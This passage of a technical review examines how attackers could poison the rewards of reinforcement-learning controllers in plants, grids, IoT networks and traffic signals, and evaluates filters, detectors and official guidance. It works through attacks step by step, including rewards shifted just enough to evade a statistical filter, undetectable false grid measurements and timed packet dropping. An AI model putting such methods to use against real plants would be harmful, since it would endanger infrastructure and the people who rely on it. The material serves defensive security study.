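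$$\text{accept }\hat r\ \text{ if }\ |\hat r-m|\le\chi s,\quad\text{otherwise discard it},$$

where $\hat r$ is the clipped reward and $\chi$ sets how strict the filter is. When the filter rejects a reward, the agent does not learn from that step at all. Accepted rewards update $m$ and $s$, so the filter can follow gradual changes.

The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Both attacks reduced the agent's performance, and at the highest attack threshold, shrinking the rewards did more damage than reversing them. With the filter, the agent kept a higher and more stable average rate under the reversal attack, and the stricter setting $\chi=1$ worked better than $\chi=2$. The paper shows the reward lost and recovered only as curves, and it calls the plotted quantity both a reward and a rate. If the curve leaves out the rewards that the filter discards, filtering would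 raise it even if the agent had learned nothing.

The paper tests the filter only against reversed rewards, which are the easiest to recognise. Suppose the mean is 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.2 and $\chi=2$. The filter accepts rewards between 1.1 and 1.9, so it rejects a reversed reward of −1.5. If the attacker instead multiplies a reward of 1.5 by 0.8, the result is 1.2 and the filter accepts it. After enough of these rewards, the mean falls to about 1.2. The filter then accepts a reward of 0.9 and rejects a genuine reward of 1.7.

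Another weakness of this type of filter is that it compares each reward with other recent rewards and ignores the action. If pump A usually earns 3, an attacker can report 3 for the wasteful schedule too, and no setting of $\chi$ would reject it.

The filter can also discard useful data. If clean rewards follow a bell curve, $\chi=1$ removes about a third of them. An agent that discovered a much better action might never learn from it, because the high reward would look like an error.

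### How many samples a reward check needs

An independent estimate of the true reward makes it possible to detect a false value that looks perfectly ordinary. The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose pump A's reported reward varies around its mean with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5, and an engineer knows from another source what the mean should be. Software averages $n$ rewards and raises an alarm if the result differs from the estimate by more than $3\sigma/\sqrt n$, a three-sigma threshold. To detect a constant shift $\Delta$ with a probability of 95%, it needs

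$$n\ge\left(\frac{(3+1.645)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The 1.645 is a safety margin. It puts the expected result far enough beyond the threshold that random noise hides the shift only 5% of the time.

| Shift | Attack on the pumps | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Rewriting the stored rewards to make schedule 2 dominant | 5 |
| 0.55 | Lowering the reward for schedule 1 from 3 to 2.45 | 18 |
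| 0.1 | Paying a small permanent bonus for schedule 2 | 540 |

The software has to test each joint action separately because the attack lowers the stored rewards for one joint action by as much as it raises them for another. With equal numbers of records for the two actions, the overall average does not change, so a single test on all the data would not detect the attack.

Occasional large changes are easier to detect in individual rewards than in the average. The attack by Tashman and Cherkaoui lowers the average reward by only 0.19, which would take about 150 samples to detect on the scale of this example. But each altered reward is 1.5 too low, or three standard deviations, so a three-sigma check on individual rewards would catch about half of them immediately.

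The sample sizes are also correct only if the rewards are independent, but plant readings taken a minute apart are often very similar. If each reading's deviation had a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, detecting the shift of 0.1 would take about 10,000 readings (roughly a week at one per minute) instead of 540.

With a three-sigma threshold, each test has a 0.27% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, so a plant that ran 20 tests every hour would get about 1.3 false alarms a day. A four-sigma threshold would reduce this to about one a month but increase the required samples from 18 to 27 and from 540 to 797. Even then, if a real attack happened once in five years, operators would investigate about 55 false alarms for every real one. The first response to an alarm should therefore be a step that causes little disruption, such as pausing learning while the existing policy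 keeps running, before anyone shuts down a process.

The independent estimate of the reward can come from a simulator, if its builders did not use records that the attacker had altered. Engineers could also calculate the expected reward from the pump's test data, or use a redundant meter on a separate network. An identical pump offers a cheap comparison, unless the attacker has poisoned the reward signals of both pumps. The agent's own critic is unsuitable because it learns from the same rewards and soon predicts them.

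Any estimate also has errors. If its random noise is as large as the reward's and each comparison uses a fresh reading, the test needs twice as many samples. A constant error is worse, because more data does not remove it. If the estimate is 0.1 too high, a test with 540 clean samples will raise a false alarm 95% of the time, as often as it would detect a real shift of 0.1. Detecting a shift that small therefore requires an estimate with a constant error much smaller than 0.1.

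A separate check makes sense when an accurate and trustworthy estimate is too slow or expensive to obtain at every step. Otherwise, engineers could train the controller on that estimate directly. A technician with a portable power meter could collect 18 readings in an afternoon, but collecting 540 would probably require a permanent meter, which would also need protection from the attacker.

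## Tests in simulated factories, water plants and IoT networks

An attacker who wants to change a controller's reward by just enough must know the reward, which plants do not publish. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who estimates the reward by observing the controller in *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things*. They trained a deep Q-network to control a simulated industrial process. The attacker used the estimated reward in two attacks, one during training and one after it.

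### Working out a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Liu and colleagues used the maximum-entropy version, which assumes that the controller usually, but not always, takes the better course. In a process without random disturbances, a sequence $\tau$ of states and actions then has the probability

$$P(\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\big(R_\theta(\tau)\big),$$

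where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward of the sequence if the reward function has the parameters $\theta$. The attacker adjusts $\theta$ until the observed sequences become as probable as possible.

Suppose pump B stays on schedule 1, and an observer sees pump A run schedule 1 in 73% of cases. The formula gives a lead of log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The true rewards of 3 and 2 fit this, but so do 13 and 12. This ambiguity doesn't hinder the attacker, because the reward change needed to reverse a preference depends only on the lead. A bigger problem is that many deep Q-learning controllers explore by choosing actions at random a fixed share of the time. How often the worse schedule runs then depends on the exploration setting instead of the lead.

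Liu and colleagues found that the attacks became more successful as the control model became more accurate, and they describe a trade-off between control performance and security. This may be because a well-trained controller follows its reward more closely, which makes the reward easier to infer from its behaviour. The attacker must first observe a trained controller, so the training-time attack best fits a plant that later retrains its controller. The study is now mainly of historical interest. It used a single agent, so it does not show how a false reward would affect a team.

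### When the learning agents are the defenders

In most later work on industrial IoT security with several learning agents, the agents guard the network by watching traffic, isolating machines and installing patches, and the researchers measure how well they stop an attack on the plant. The agents' reward comes from a simulator or a labelled dataset that records exactly what the attacker has done, so these experiments assume that nobody interferes with their learning.

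*Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2025) simulates a small factory with eight PLC-driven subsystems and 64 sensors. Each subsystem has an agent that can do nothing, raise an alert, quarantine the subsystem or patch it. A coordinator can cut off part of the network, patch several subsystems or restart compromised machines. The attacker is also a learning agent and can scan the network, spread through it, overload it or tamper with data.

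Each local agent $i$ receives

$$r_i=\begin{cases}+1&\text{for a correct detection}\\-0.2&\text{for a false alarm}\\-1&\text{for a missed compromise}\end{cases}$$

and the coordinator receives

$$R=-0.1\,|\text{Comp}(t)|-0.01\,\text{downtime}+0.2\,\text{uptime},$$

where $|\text{Comp}(t)|$ is the number of compromised subsystems at time $t$. The simulator knows all these quantities. A plant would have to get them from records that an intruder might reach.

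| Term | What a plant would calculate it from | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detection, false alarm, miss | Investigations and security logs | Remove the traces of a real intrusion |
| Number of compromised subsystems | The same logs | Make compromised subsystems look clean |
| Uptime and downtime | Status messages from the PLCs | Report a stopped machine as running |

Suppose an intruder controls one subsystem, but the logs show it as clean. The local agent should receive a reward of 1 for quarantining the subsystem and −1 for ignoring it. With the false logs, quarantine counts as a false alarm and earns −0.2, while ignoring the subsystem presumably earns 0. An agent that kept learning from these logs would learn to leave the intruder alone. The simulated attacker cannot corrupt rewards this way, because its tampering changes the data in a subsystem but the simulator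 still scores the defenders against the true state.

Alqithami compared the full system with the same kind of agents without a coordinator, and with a rule-based detector. The table gives averages of the three runs. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks that the system finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

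| | Rules | Agents without coordinator | Agents with coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 50.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Mean time to detection | 99 | 500 | 500 |

The averages show no meaningful difference between the hierarchical system and other multi-agent methods, although the abstract says it substantially outperforms them and responds faster. The text also gives detection rates above 90%, which do not match a recall of 70%. With 24 local agents, the coordinator made training about seven times slower. The rules found attacks much sooner than either team, but they raised so many false alarms that they would catch some attacks early by chance.

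The paper also includes a flawed proof that the attacker cannot hold every subsystem indefinitely if the defenders' penalty $c$ for each compromised subsystem exceeds the attacker's reward $r_a$. The proof goes from the inequality $r_a\varrho N-c\varrho N\le0$, where $\varrho$ is the long-run share of the $N$ subsystems under the attacker's control, to the bound $\varrho\le r_a/c$. But when $c>r_a$, the inequality holds for every $\varrho$ from 0 to 1, so it doesn't limit $\varrho$.

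Xu and colleagues, whose weighted reward for a team of defenders appeared earlier, report better figures, with a detection rate of 97.2%, over 80% fewer false positives and a response four times as fast. Their main data are recordings from the Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed, a working water-treatment plant built for research. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. When these were replayed, software checked each decision against the correct labels, so the security part of the reward contained no errors. The replay is also a weak test of process safety, because isolating the wrong pump would not affect the recorded tank levels.

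### Agents that manage trust

Learning agents can also help a network decide which of its devices to trust. Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar (2025), in *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT*, simulated 16 devices that jointly maintain a blockchain, a shared record to which a committee of delegates approves additions. Each device has a trust score

$$\tau=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ counts evidence of good behaviour and $\beta$ evidence of bad behaviour. Devices with high scores are more likely to become delegates, and the software labels any device below 0.45 as malicious. About five of the 16 devices are malicious.

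At each step, the learning agents can only shrink the share of devices that serve as delegates by 10%, keep it the same, or enlarge it by 10%, so they don't choose the labels directly. Padia and colleagues compared a tabular Q-learning agent, a deep Q-learning agent, and a team of 16 agents, one per device, that share a reward and neural network parameters. The table below gives their F1 scores for finding malicious devices.

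| Attack | Q-table | Deep Q-learning | Multi-agent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers disrupt at random, without coordination | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Attackers praise each other and denounce honest devices | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Attackers adapt to the defence | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attackers send conflicting messages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attackers behave well for 25 episodes, then strike | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

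The Q-table's score of 0.50 is close to useless, because a rule that labelled all 16 devices as malicious would score 0.48. The team's lead against colluding attackers is consistent with the idea that distributed defenders cope better with coordinated attacks. The evidence is weak, though, because the whole comparison uses one random seed, and the paper's introduction gives deep Q-learning 0.62 instead of 0.68 for the same test.

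All three learners collapsed under the last attack, which Padia and colleagues call time-delayed poisoning. A simplified calculation shows why. Every device starts with $\alpha=\beta=8$. If each observation counts as 1, a new device's score falls below the 0.45 threshold after two bad observations. After 40 good observations, a device has a score of 0.86, and it takes 51 bad ones to bring it below the threshold. The simulation also cuts $\alpha$ after confirmed misconduct, which would make the score fall faster. Meanwhile, the trusted attackers denounce the honest devices, which end up labelled as malicious.

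Despite its name, this attack does not poison the agents' reward. The simulator calculates the reward from the devices' true identities, basing most of it on the F1 score and deducting 3 for every malicious device missed. When the attack began, the reward per episode fell from between 4,000 and 6,000 to around zero or below, and it stayed low for the remaining 75 episodes. The lower reward gave the agents an accurate sign that something was wrong, but changing the number of delegates could not repair the trust scores.

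An operator of a real network would not get even that warning because, as Padia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a list of the malicious devices. If the operator used the trust scores instead, the attackers would count as honest, and the reward, now corrupted too, would stay high while the defence failed. The multi-agent team has another weakness, because some of its agents run on malicious devices and contribute to the shared parameters. None of the five attacks tested interferes with those contributions. Such interference could be the most damaging attack, based on Figura and colleagues' theorem about a dishonest team member, though their theorem applies to a different sharing rule.

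### Detectors trained on contaminated plant data

An anomaly detector that watches a controller needs training data too, and these often come from the same historian. An intruder who can rewrite stored rewards may therefore be able to weaken the detector at the same time. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on about 450,000 SWaT records, 12% of them from attacks. Each detector learned only from records presented as normal. The researchers contaminated this training data in three ways:

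- They added randomly chosen attack records and treated them as normal.
- They added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- They added random noise to some of the normal records.

The added or altered records amounted to 1% to 10% of the clean training set. After each contamination, the researchers set the alarm threshold again using clean, labelled data, then tested the detector on other clean data. The table gives the F1 score with clean training data and the lowest score under any contamination, calculated from the largest drop the paper reports.

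| Detector | Clean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (reconstructs sequences) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder (reconstructs single records) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
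| Histograms | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Three of the five best detectors ended up no more useful than one that raised an alarm at every record, which would score about 0.22. Even random attack records equal to 1% of the training set cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.85 to 0.34 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44.

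The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a new record lies from the fifth-closest training record. Once five records of an attack are in the training data, further records of that attack look normal. PCA instead describes the whole dataset by its main directions of variation, which a few added records hardly change. It trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the LSTM autoencoder, but it missed 31% of attack records even with clean training data, while the LSTM autoencoder missed 20%. Contamination did not worsen the isolation forest's detection, but it missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data.

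For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so some added records may come from seconds before or after the test records. This probably makes the contamination look more harmful than an accidental mix-up of files would be. The exaggeration is smaller if an intruder plants matching records in the historian before attacking. Using clean data to set the thresholds makes the contamination look less harmful, because a plant with a compromised historian may have no clean data.

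Random noise had little effect, but the test was mild. The noise added to each sensor had a standard deviation only 15% as large as that of the sensor's readings, and no preferred direction. An attacker who poisons rewards shifts them consistently in one direction. Ozbek and colleagues warn that their result does not cover biased or coordinated changes.

One possible remedy is to clean the data before training the detector. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents a tool for this. Cleaning took about 10 minutes per contaminated dataset, compared with about 40 minutes for training the detectors. The tests used mainly cybersecurity datasets and images.

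### Power grids

Researchers have attacked learned grid controllers for several years, mostly by feeding them false observations after training. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) reports that false measurements cut the average reward by over 75% in a task where an agent changes how the grid is connected. In a second task, an attack could make a battery charge at peak demand and overload a line. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a voltage controller on deliberately falsified inputs but, like the 2021 paper, left the reward signal intact. In simulation, the controller kept voltages stable when its inputs were falsified.

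The rewards in this field would be easy to corrupt. *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* (2022) trains an agent to counter malicious settings in solar inverters. Its reward penalises the largest voltage imbalance and the largest oscillation anywhere in the network. If 49 meters correctly report an imbalance of 1% and one falsely reports 10%, the agent is penalised for 10%, whereas a reward based on the average would penalise it for only 1.18%. Using the maximum does make it harder to hide a problem, because the attacker has to falsify the readings of every meter that shows it.

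Two studies train several agents on microgrids, small local grids that can run on their own. In *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agents are again defenders, which correct voltages after an attacker has changed the set-points. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) comes closer to attacking the learning itself. It simulates four connected microgrids, each with its own agent. An outside attacker falsifies measurements, and a malicious microgrid may send harmful updates to the server that combines what the agents have learned.

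The false measurements can defeat a physical consistency check. In a simplified grid model, the readings are $z=Hx$ plus noise, where $x$ is the state of the grid and the matrix $H$ describes how the lines connect it to the meters. An attacker who knows $H$ adds $Ha$ to the readings, for some vector $a$ of their choice. The result is

$$z+Ha=H(x+a)+\text{noise},$$

which is exactly what honest meters would report if the state were $x+a$. The check finds nothing wrong. The agents respond by slightly changing the electrical properties of some lines, so that the true matrix becomes $H'$ and a lie built from the old $H$ no longer fits. They can also redirect battery power, change the exchange between microgrids or disconnect a microgrid altogether.

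Peivand and Nosratabadi report that the system kept coordinated attacks under control and protected the learning process. The reward includes a bonus for detecting a real attack and a penalty for a false alarm, so calculating it requires knowing when an attack is under way, which the simulator records. The remaining terms cover costs, voltage violations, overloaded lines and unserved customers, which a real microgrid would measure with the kind of meters whose readings the attacker falsifies.

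The server's rule for combining the microgrids' updates has two weaknesses. It uses a trimmed mean, and the cited convergence guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of the members to be dishonest, so with four microgrids it tolerates none. The server also weights each microgrid by its average reward and detection quality, both of which the microgrid reports itself. If three report a reward of 100, one reports 1,000 and their detection scores are equal, the last receives 77% of the weight. The formulas leave unclear how much this matters. As defined, the trimmed mean produces one common update, and weights that add up to 1 cannot change it. If the server weights the individual updates instead, a microgrid could dominate the combined update by reporting a false reward.

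### Traffic signals

Traffic-signal controllers can get their data from radio messages that vehicles send. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulates a real junction in Cologne run by a trained controller. The attacker controls the reports from one approach road and can add up to 20 non-existent vehicles per lane.

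| Attack | Average waiting time |
|---|---|
| None | About 5 seconds |
| Random exaggeration | About 10 seconds |
| Always reporting the maximum | About 17 seconds |
| Reports chosen with an imitation of the controller | 15 to 16 seconds |
| Reports chosen with full knowledge of the controller | About 17 seconds |

Knowledge of the controller added almost nothing, so keeping the policy secret would not protect the junction. An attacker who could alter every reading in any direction raised the wait to about 56 seconds. The policy was fixed, and the simulator calculated the reward from the real traffic:

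$$r_t=\frac{WT_{t-\Delta t}-WT_t}{200}+\frac{QL_{t-\Delta t}-QL_t}{40}.$$

$WT$ is the total waiting time of the vehicles at the front of the queues, $QL$ is the total queue length and $\Delta t$ is the ten-second interval between decisions.

A controller that kept learning from the reports would also receive a false reward, but only if the exaggeration changed over time. A constant exaggeration cancels out because the formula subtracts each interval's queue from the previous one. Suppose 40 false vehicles appear while other roads have a green light and vanish when the attacker's road gets one. They lower the reward by 1 when they appear and raise it by 1 when they vanish. The controller would learn to favour the attacker's road, just as it would if the vehicles were real.

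In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021), every junction has its own learned controller, and a group of vehicles learns which false reports shorten its journeys. The controllers are already trained, so the false reports affect their decisions but not what they have learned.

### No test of the full combination

None of these experiments combines several learning agents, an industrial setting and a corrupted reward. The wireless study *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* corrupts the reward, but it has one agent, and its attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm. An attack by Ren and colleagues on learned traffic-signal control may be an exception. Saleh and colleagues list it as altering the reward and requiring control of several nodes, but this does not show whether several agents were learning.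 They also class it as unrealistic because it changes the reward inside the system instead of a message that an attacker could send.

The microgrid simulation could fill this gap with a modest change. Researchers could use the falsified readings to calculate the costs and voltage violations in one microgrid's reward, let all four agents learn, and score them on the true values. They could then repeat the test with the false readings only in the observations, and again with them in both the reward and the observations. Comparing the three results would separate the damage caused by the false reward from that caused by false observations, and the other three microgrids' scores would show how far the damage spreads.

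## What real incidents, official guidance and literature reviews show

The incidents below cannot replace the missing experiment, but they show that intruders can reach the places where someone could alter a reward. None of the published accounts describes a learning controller or a false reward.

The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that reward poisoning does not happen in working plants. Few companies disclose that they use learning controllers, and a poisoned controller may just look badly tuned. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 plants run controllers that keep learning, and that owners recognise and publish one attack in ten. If each plant has a 1% chance of an attack every year, the chance of no public report in five years is about 90%. If the yearly risk is 10%, the chance is still about 37%. Five years without a report would therefore favour the lower risk by only about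 2.5 to 1.

### Intruders who can change readings

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has warned operators about a series of incidents involving internet-connected industrial control systems. In one, intruders tampered with municipal water pressure values and degraded service, according to *Cyber Centre warns hack tampered with pressure at Canadian water treatment plant*.

The effect on a learning controller would depend on which value the intruders changed. A false pressure reading would corrupt a reward like that of Xu and colleagues. If intruders instead changed a set-point (the level the equipment is set to maintain), the real pressure would change. The controller would then receive an accurate reward but credit it to the wrong action, as happens when an attacker overrides an agent's choice.

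In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The advisory reports that intruders were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, that can read and write the memory, configuration data and control programs of Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The most targeted sectors included manufacturing, energy, water and chemicals. The advisory describes potential damage, and the agencies judged that the intruders were probably studying plants and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption.

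Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that the US government had already warned of Iranian hackers targeting internet-exposed industrial systems from several manufacturers.

The advisory mentions AI only as the intruders' tool, so any effect on rewards is an inference. Reward code could calculate a score from readings held in a PLC's memory. An intruder who overwrote the power meter's value there would falsify the live reward, the historian's copy and any training set that engineers later built from that copy. A cryptographic signature added after the data leaves the PLC would not reveal the change, because the value would already be false when it was signed.

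This route is limited because it affects only new records. Suppose the historian holds 100 correct records of both pumps running schedule 1, each with a reward of 3 per pump. The intruder falsifies the next 58 to 0, which lowers the average to 1.9. If pump B runs schedule 1, pump A now appears to earn more from the wasteful schedule 2 (2 instead of 1.9), and vice versa. But neither pump gains from schedule 2 if the other already runs it, and the intruder cannot change that without new records of both pumps running schedule 2, which well-run pumps don't produce. One pump would probably switch and the other stay. Their true combined reward would fall from 6 to 3, instead of to 0 as in the attack on the whole dataset.

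The targeted models include safety controllers, and the agencies warn that intruders could manipulate interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. Interlocks therefore might not stop a controller that has learned dangerous behaviour from a false reward, because the intruder who falsified the reward may also have changed the interlocks.

A patient attacker may at first find read access more useful than write access, because it provides the records needed to estimate a controller's reward, as in the inverse-reinforcement-learning study by Liu and colleagues.

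The agencies advise operators to keep PLCs off the internet, restrict who can program them, and raise an alert when someone writes to them outside a maintenance period. They also suggest one-way gateways for historian connections where appropriate. These let readings leave the control network but let nothing back in, so someone who takes over the historian can't use that connection to reach the PLCs. A one-way gateway does not stop false readings from leaving the network. A learning controller on the historian's side would also need a separate, protected path to send its decisions to the plant.

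### Blocking messages without reading them

An attacker may be able to disrupt a plant without entering its network. *ICS-Sniper* (Mitra, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies plants whose supervisory software runs in the cloud and coordinates the PLCs through an encrypted connection. The attacker sits on the internet route between the software and the PLCs, for instance as a rogue employee of an internet provider, but cannot read the messages and doesn't know the control program.

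The attacker can still see the size, timing and direction of the packets. PLCs communicate in regular cycles, and the pattern changes when part of the plant moves to a new state, such as when a valve closes. To find the cycle, Mitra and colleagues used phase folding, a method from astronomy that cuts the record into stretches of equal length, overlays them, and finds the length at which the most events line up. Once the attacker knows when changes of state occur, it waits for a later operating cycle and drops packets just before and during one of these changes, which delays the plant's operations.

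The University of British Columbia researchers tested this on two laboratory models of the SWaT water-treatment plant. In *Cyber Threat Without Hacking into a System*, gHale (2026) points out that one model used software PLCs and the other used real ones, but both simulated the water.

| Test | What the attacker did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software PLCs, first attack | Dropped packets for 14 minutes | Clean-water distribution started 15 minutes late |
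| Software PLCs, second attack | Dropped packets at critical moments | A valve stayed open over nine minutes too long |
| Real PLCs | Dropped packets for one minute | Clean-water distribution started two minutes late |

The attack was hard to detect, but the evidence supports a narrower claim than gHale's statement that it evaded the detectors tested. Mitra and colleagues report that no attack triggered both types of detector before it affected the plant, so one type may have raised an alarm in time.

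No agent learned anything in these tests, so the effect on rewards has to be worked out. Mitra and colleagues note that when messages go missing, the plant's controllers carry on with the last data they received. Suppose a pump's reward code does the same. Pump B stays on schedule 1, and pump A changes schedule every ten steps, earning 3 from schedule 1 and 2 from schedule 2. If the attacker blocks the first $d$ readings after every change, with $d$ below ten, the code repeats the previous schedule's reward for those steps. The average rewards become

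$$3-\frac{d}{10}\ \text{ for schedule 1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2+\frac{d}{10}\ \text{ for schedule 2.}$$

Blocking three readings after each change shrinks schedule 1's lead from 1 to 0.4. To reverse that lead, the attacker would have to block more than half of all readings, which operators should notice. Blocking a few readings at well-chosen times would therefore slow learning but not cause the agents to learn the wasteful schedule.

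Unlike the reward-delay attack by Sarkar and colleagues, this one requires no access to the learner's computer. The learner can avoid stale rewards by ignoring any step for which no fresh reading arrives. But the ignored steps would always come just after a change, so an agent would never learn about harm caused by the change itself, such as pressure surges.

gHale reports that the researchers suggest defending by padding messages to hide their size, varying their timing, or giving critical messages an alternative route. Changes in timing must stay within the equipment's deadlines.

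### What official guidance asks of operators

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that controls physical processes. On 3 December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide for OT owners. It lists reinforcement learning as a machine learning technique. Its table of AI risks and its section on data security do not mention rewards, but much of its advice on training data applies to rewards too. The right-hand column below is an inference from that advice.

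| What CISA and its partners advise | What it would mean for a reward |
|---|---|
| Know where training data is stored, and control who can view or modify it | Put the same controls on stored rewards and on the reward code |
| Protect data from deliberate or accidental poisoning and from dependence on synthetic data | Check the plant records behind a training simulator |
| Train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses | Compare the reward with a separate meter |
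| Update and validate models regularly | Protect the reward every time the controller retrains |
| Make sure that AI-enabled processes can revert to traditional automation or manual control | Keep a controller that does not rely on the learned policy |

In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, CISA and its partners ask the operator to log every access to the data and every change to it. Such a log would have exposed the attack that changed the pumps' stored rewards by a total of 440, because that attack rewrites old records, which there is rarely a good reason to change. The log would not help if an intruder falsified the reading inside the PLC, since the historian would then record the false value as an ordinary new entry.

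The advice to update models regularly makes sense for a model that predicts failures, because its accuracy drops as machines wear. But each retraining of a learning controller gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the reward. Its owner should therefore retrain it when there is a reason, such as new equipment or a measured loss of efficiency, rather than on a fixed schedule.

The agencies list gradual loss of accuracy as a risk and recommend monitoring and oversight. This advice is also harder to apply to a learning controller than to a model that predicts machine failures. An operator can check a failure prediction against what later happens to the machine. The most convenient measure of a learning controller's performance is its reward, which may be corrupted, so operators also need an independent measure, such as the site's electricity bill.

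The agencies also warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime. Even a strict reward check, like the four-sigma test described earlier, would add to these false alarms.

Under the guidance, operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and staff need to keep the skills to run the plant by hand. Yokogawa's agents at Fadhili already control part of the process directly. A human in the loop is more likely to notice a dangerous valve position than to notice a schedule that uses a few per cent more steam. Switching to manual control stops a poisoned policy immediately, but if engineers then retrain the controller on the same records, it may well learn the same policy again.

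### What a review of 50 industrial studies covers

Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, reviewed attacks on machine learning in industrial networks and defences against them. They searched the databases of five publishers for work from 2019 to 2026 and found 5,198 publications. Screening titles and abstracts left 157, and the final review covers 50, including two from an additional search. They included only studies with experiments, preferred journal articles, and excluded preprints without peer review.

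None of their seven types of attack is reward poisoning. One type is called reinforcement learning, but in most of that work the attacker does the learning. In one study, a program was trained to falsify sensor readings, and after about 600 training episodes a rule-based detector's success rate had fallen from 100% to 0%. Of the three reinforcement learning studies, only the one by Liu and colleagues covers an attack on a learning controller.

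Three further studies poison the training data of classifiers or detectors. In the largest reported effect, an intrusion detector's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.5%, and filtering the data restored it to 96.7%. One of the three studies tests federated learning on standard image datasets, which bear little resemblance to factory data.

The selection rules explain part of the gap. The search required one of the phrases "adversarial machine learning", "adversarial attack" or "adversarial defense" together with an industrial term, so it could miss an article that used the term "reward poisoning" instead. The rules also exclude most of the proofs and game experiments described in earlier sections. The review is therefore better evidence that reward poisoning is rare in industrial experiments than that researchers have ignored it.

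In their review, Alsaidlani and colleagues note that an attacker may falsify live sensor data to mislead a running system, and that engineers may later use the same data for retraining. They say this link between two types of attack deserves more study. If a controller's reward depends on those sensors, the retraining would use false rewards as well as false observations.

### Realism and the cost of defences

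The review contains little evidence from real equipment. Alsaidlani and colleagues write that few studies tested their methods in real industrial environments, but give no count. Only one study reported a physical timing measurement, in an attack that varied a motor's speed between 100 and 280 revolutions per minute. Another used a real Siemens PLC to control simulated water tanks.

Many studies also assume an attacker who knows more than a real one probably would. Of the 28 attack studies, 50% assume only white-box access, 21% only black-box access and 18% something in between. These shares are approximate because at least one of the 28 describes a detector, which also appears among the defences.

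Alsaidlani and colleagues suggest that a realistic attacker on a learning controller should need only to interact with the system and observe its feedback, without access to the reward function. That is a sensible assumption about an outsider, but an intruder could use the tools in the NSA's advisory, which can write to PLC memory, to falsify the inputs to a reward function without seeing the function. Tests that give the attacker control of one or two sensors, but no knowledge of the learning software, would fit that case better than tests that allow only interaction or give full access to the reward function.

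The choice of test data is another weakness. The review's conclusion lists NSL-KDD, a widely used network traffic dataset, among benchmarks with realistic industrial scenarios. This contradicts the review's own assessment of datasets, since NSL-KDD was designed for general intrusion detection and does not represent control loops or the links between sensors and machines.

Alsaidlani and colleagues recommend testing detectors on at least one dataset from a physical process and one from an industrial network. This would make detectors easier to compare, but recorded data, like the SWaT replay described earlier, cannot change in response to a misled controller's actions. They also propose a shared simulator with configurable timing limits and sensor noise, which would be more useful for studying false rewards.

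The defences with the best reported results tend to be the hardest to run on small industrial computers:

| Defence | Reported benefit | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked data | Accuracy under attack 4% to 15% higher | Expensive training, cheap to run afterwards |
| Monitoring during operation | Strong detection with few false alarms | Up to 21 seconds per prediction in one system |
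| Detecting suspicious inputs | Often over 99% accuracy | Moderate to high, and less reliable against mixed attacks |
| Several defences combined | The broadest protection | The highest overall, with 29% more training time in one system |

The studies used different attacks and datasets, so the rows are not directly comparable. Most also do not report the time, memory and energy a defence needs on a realistic device.

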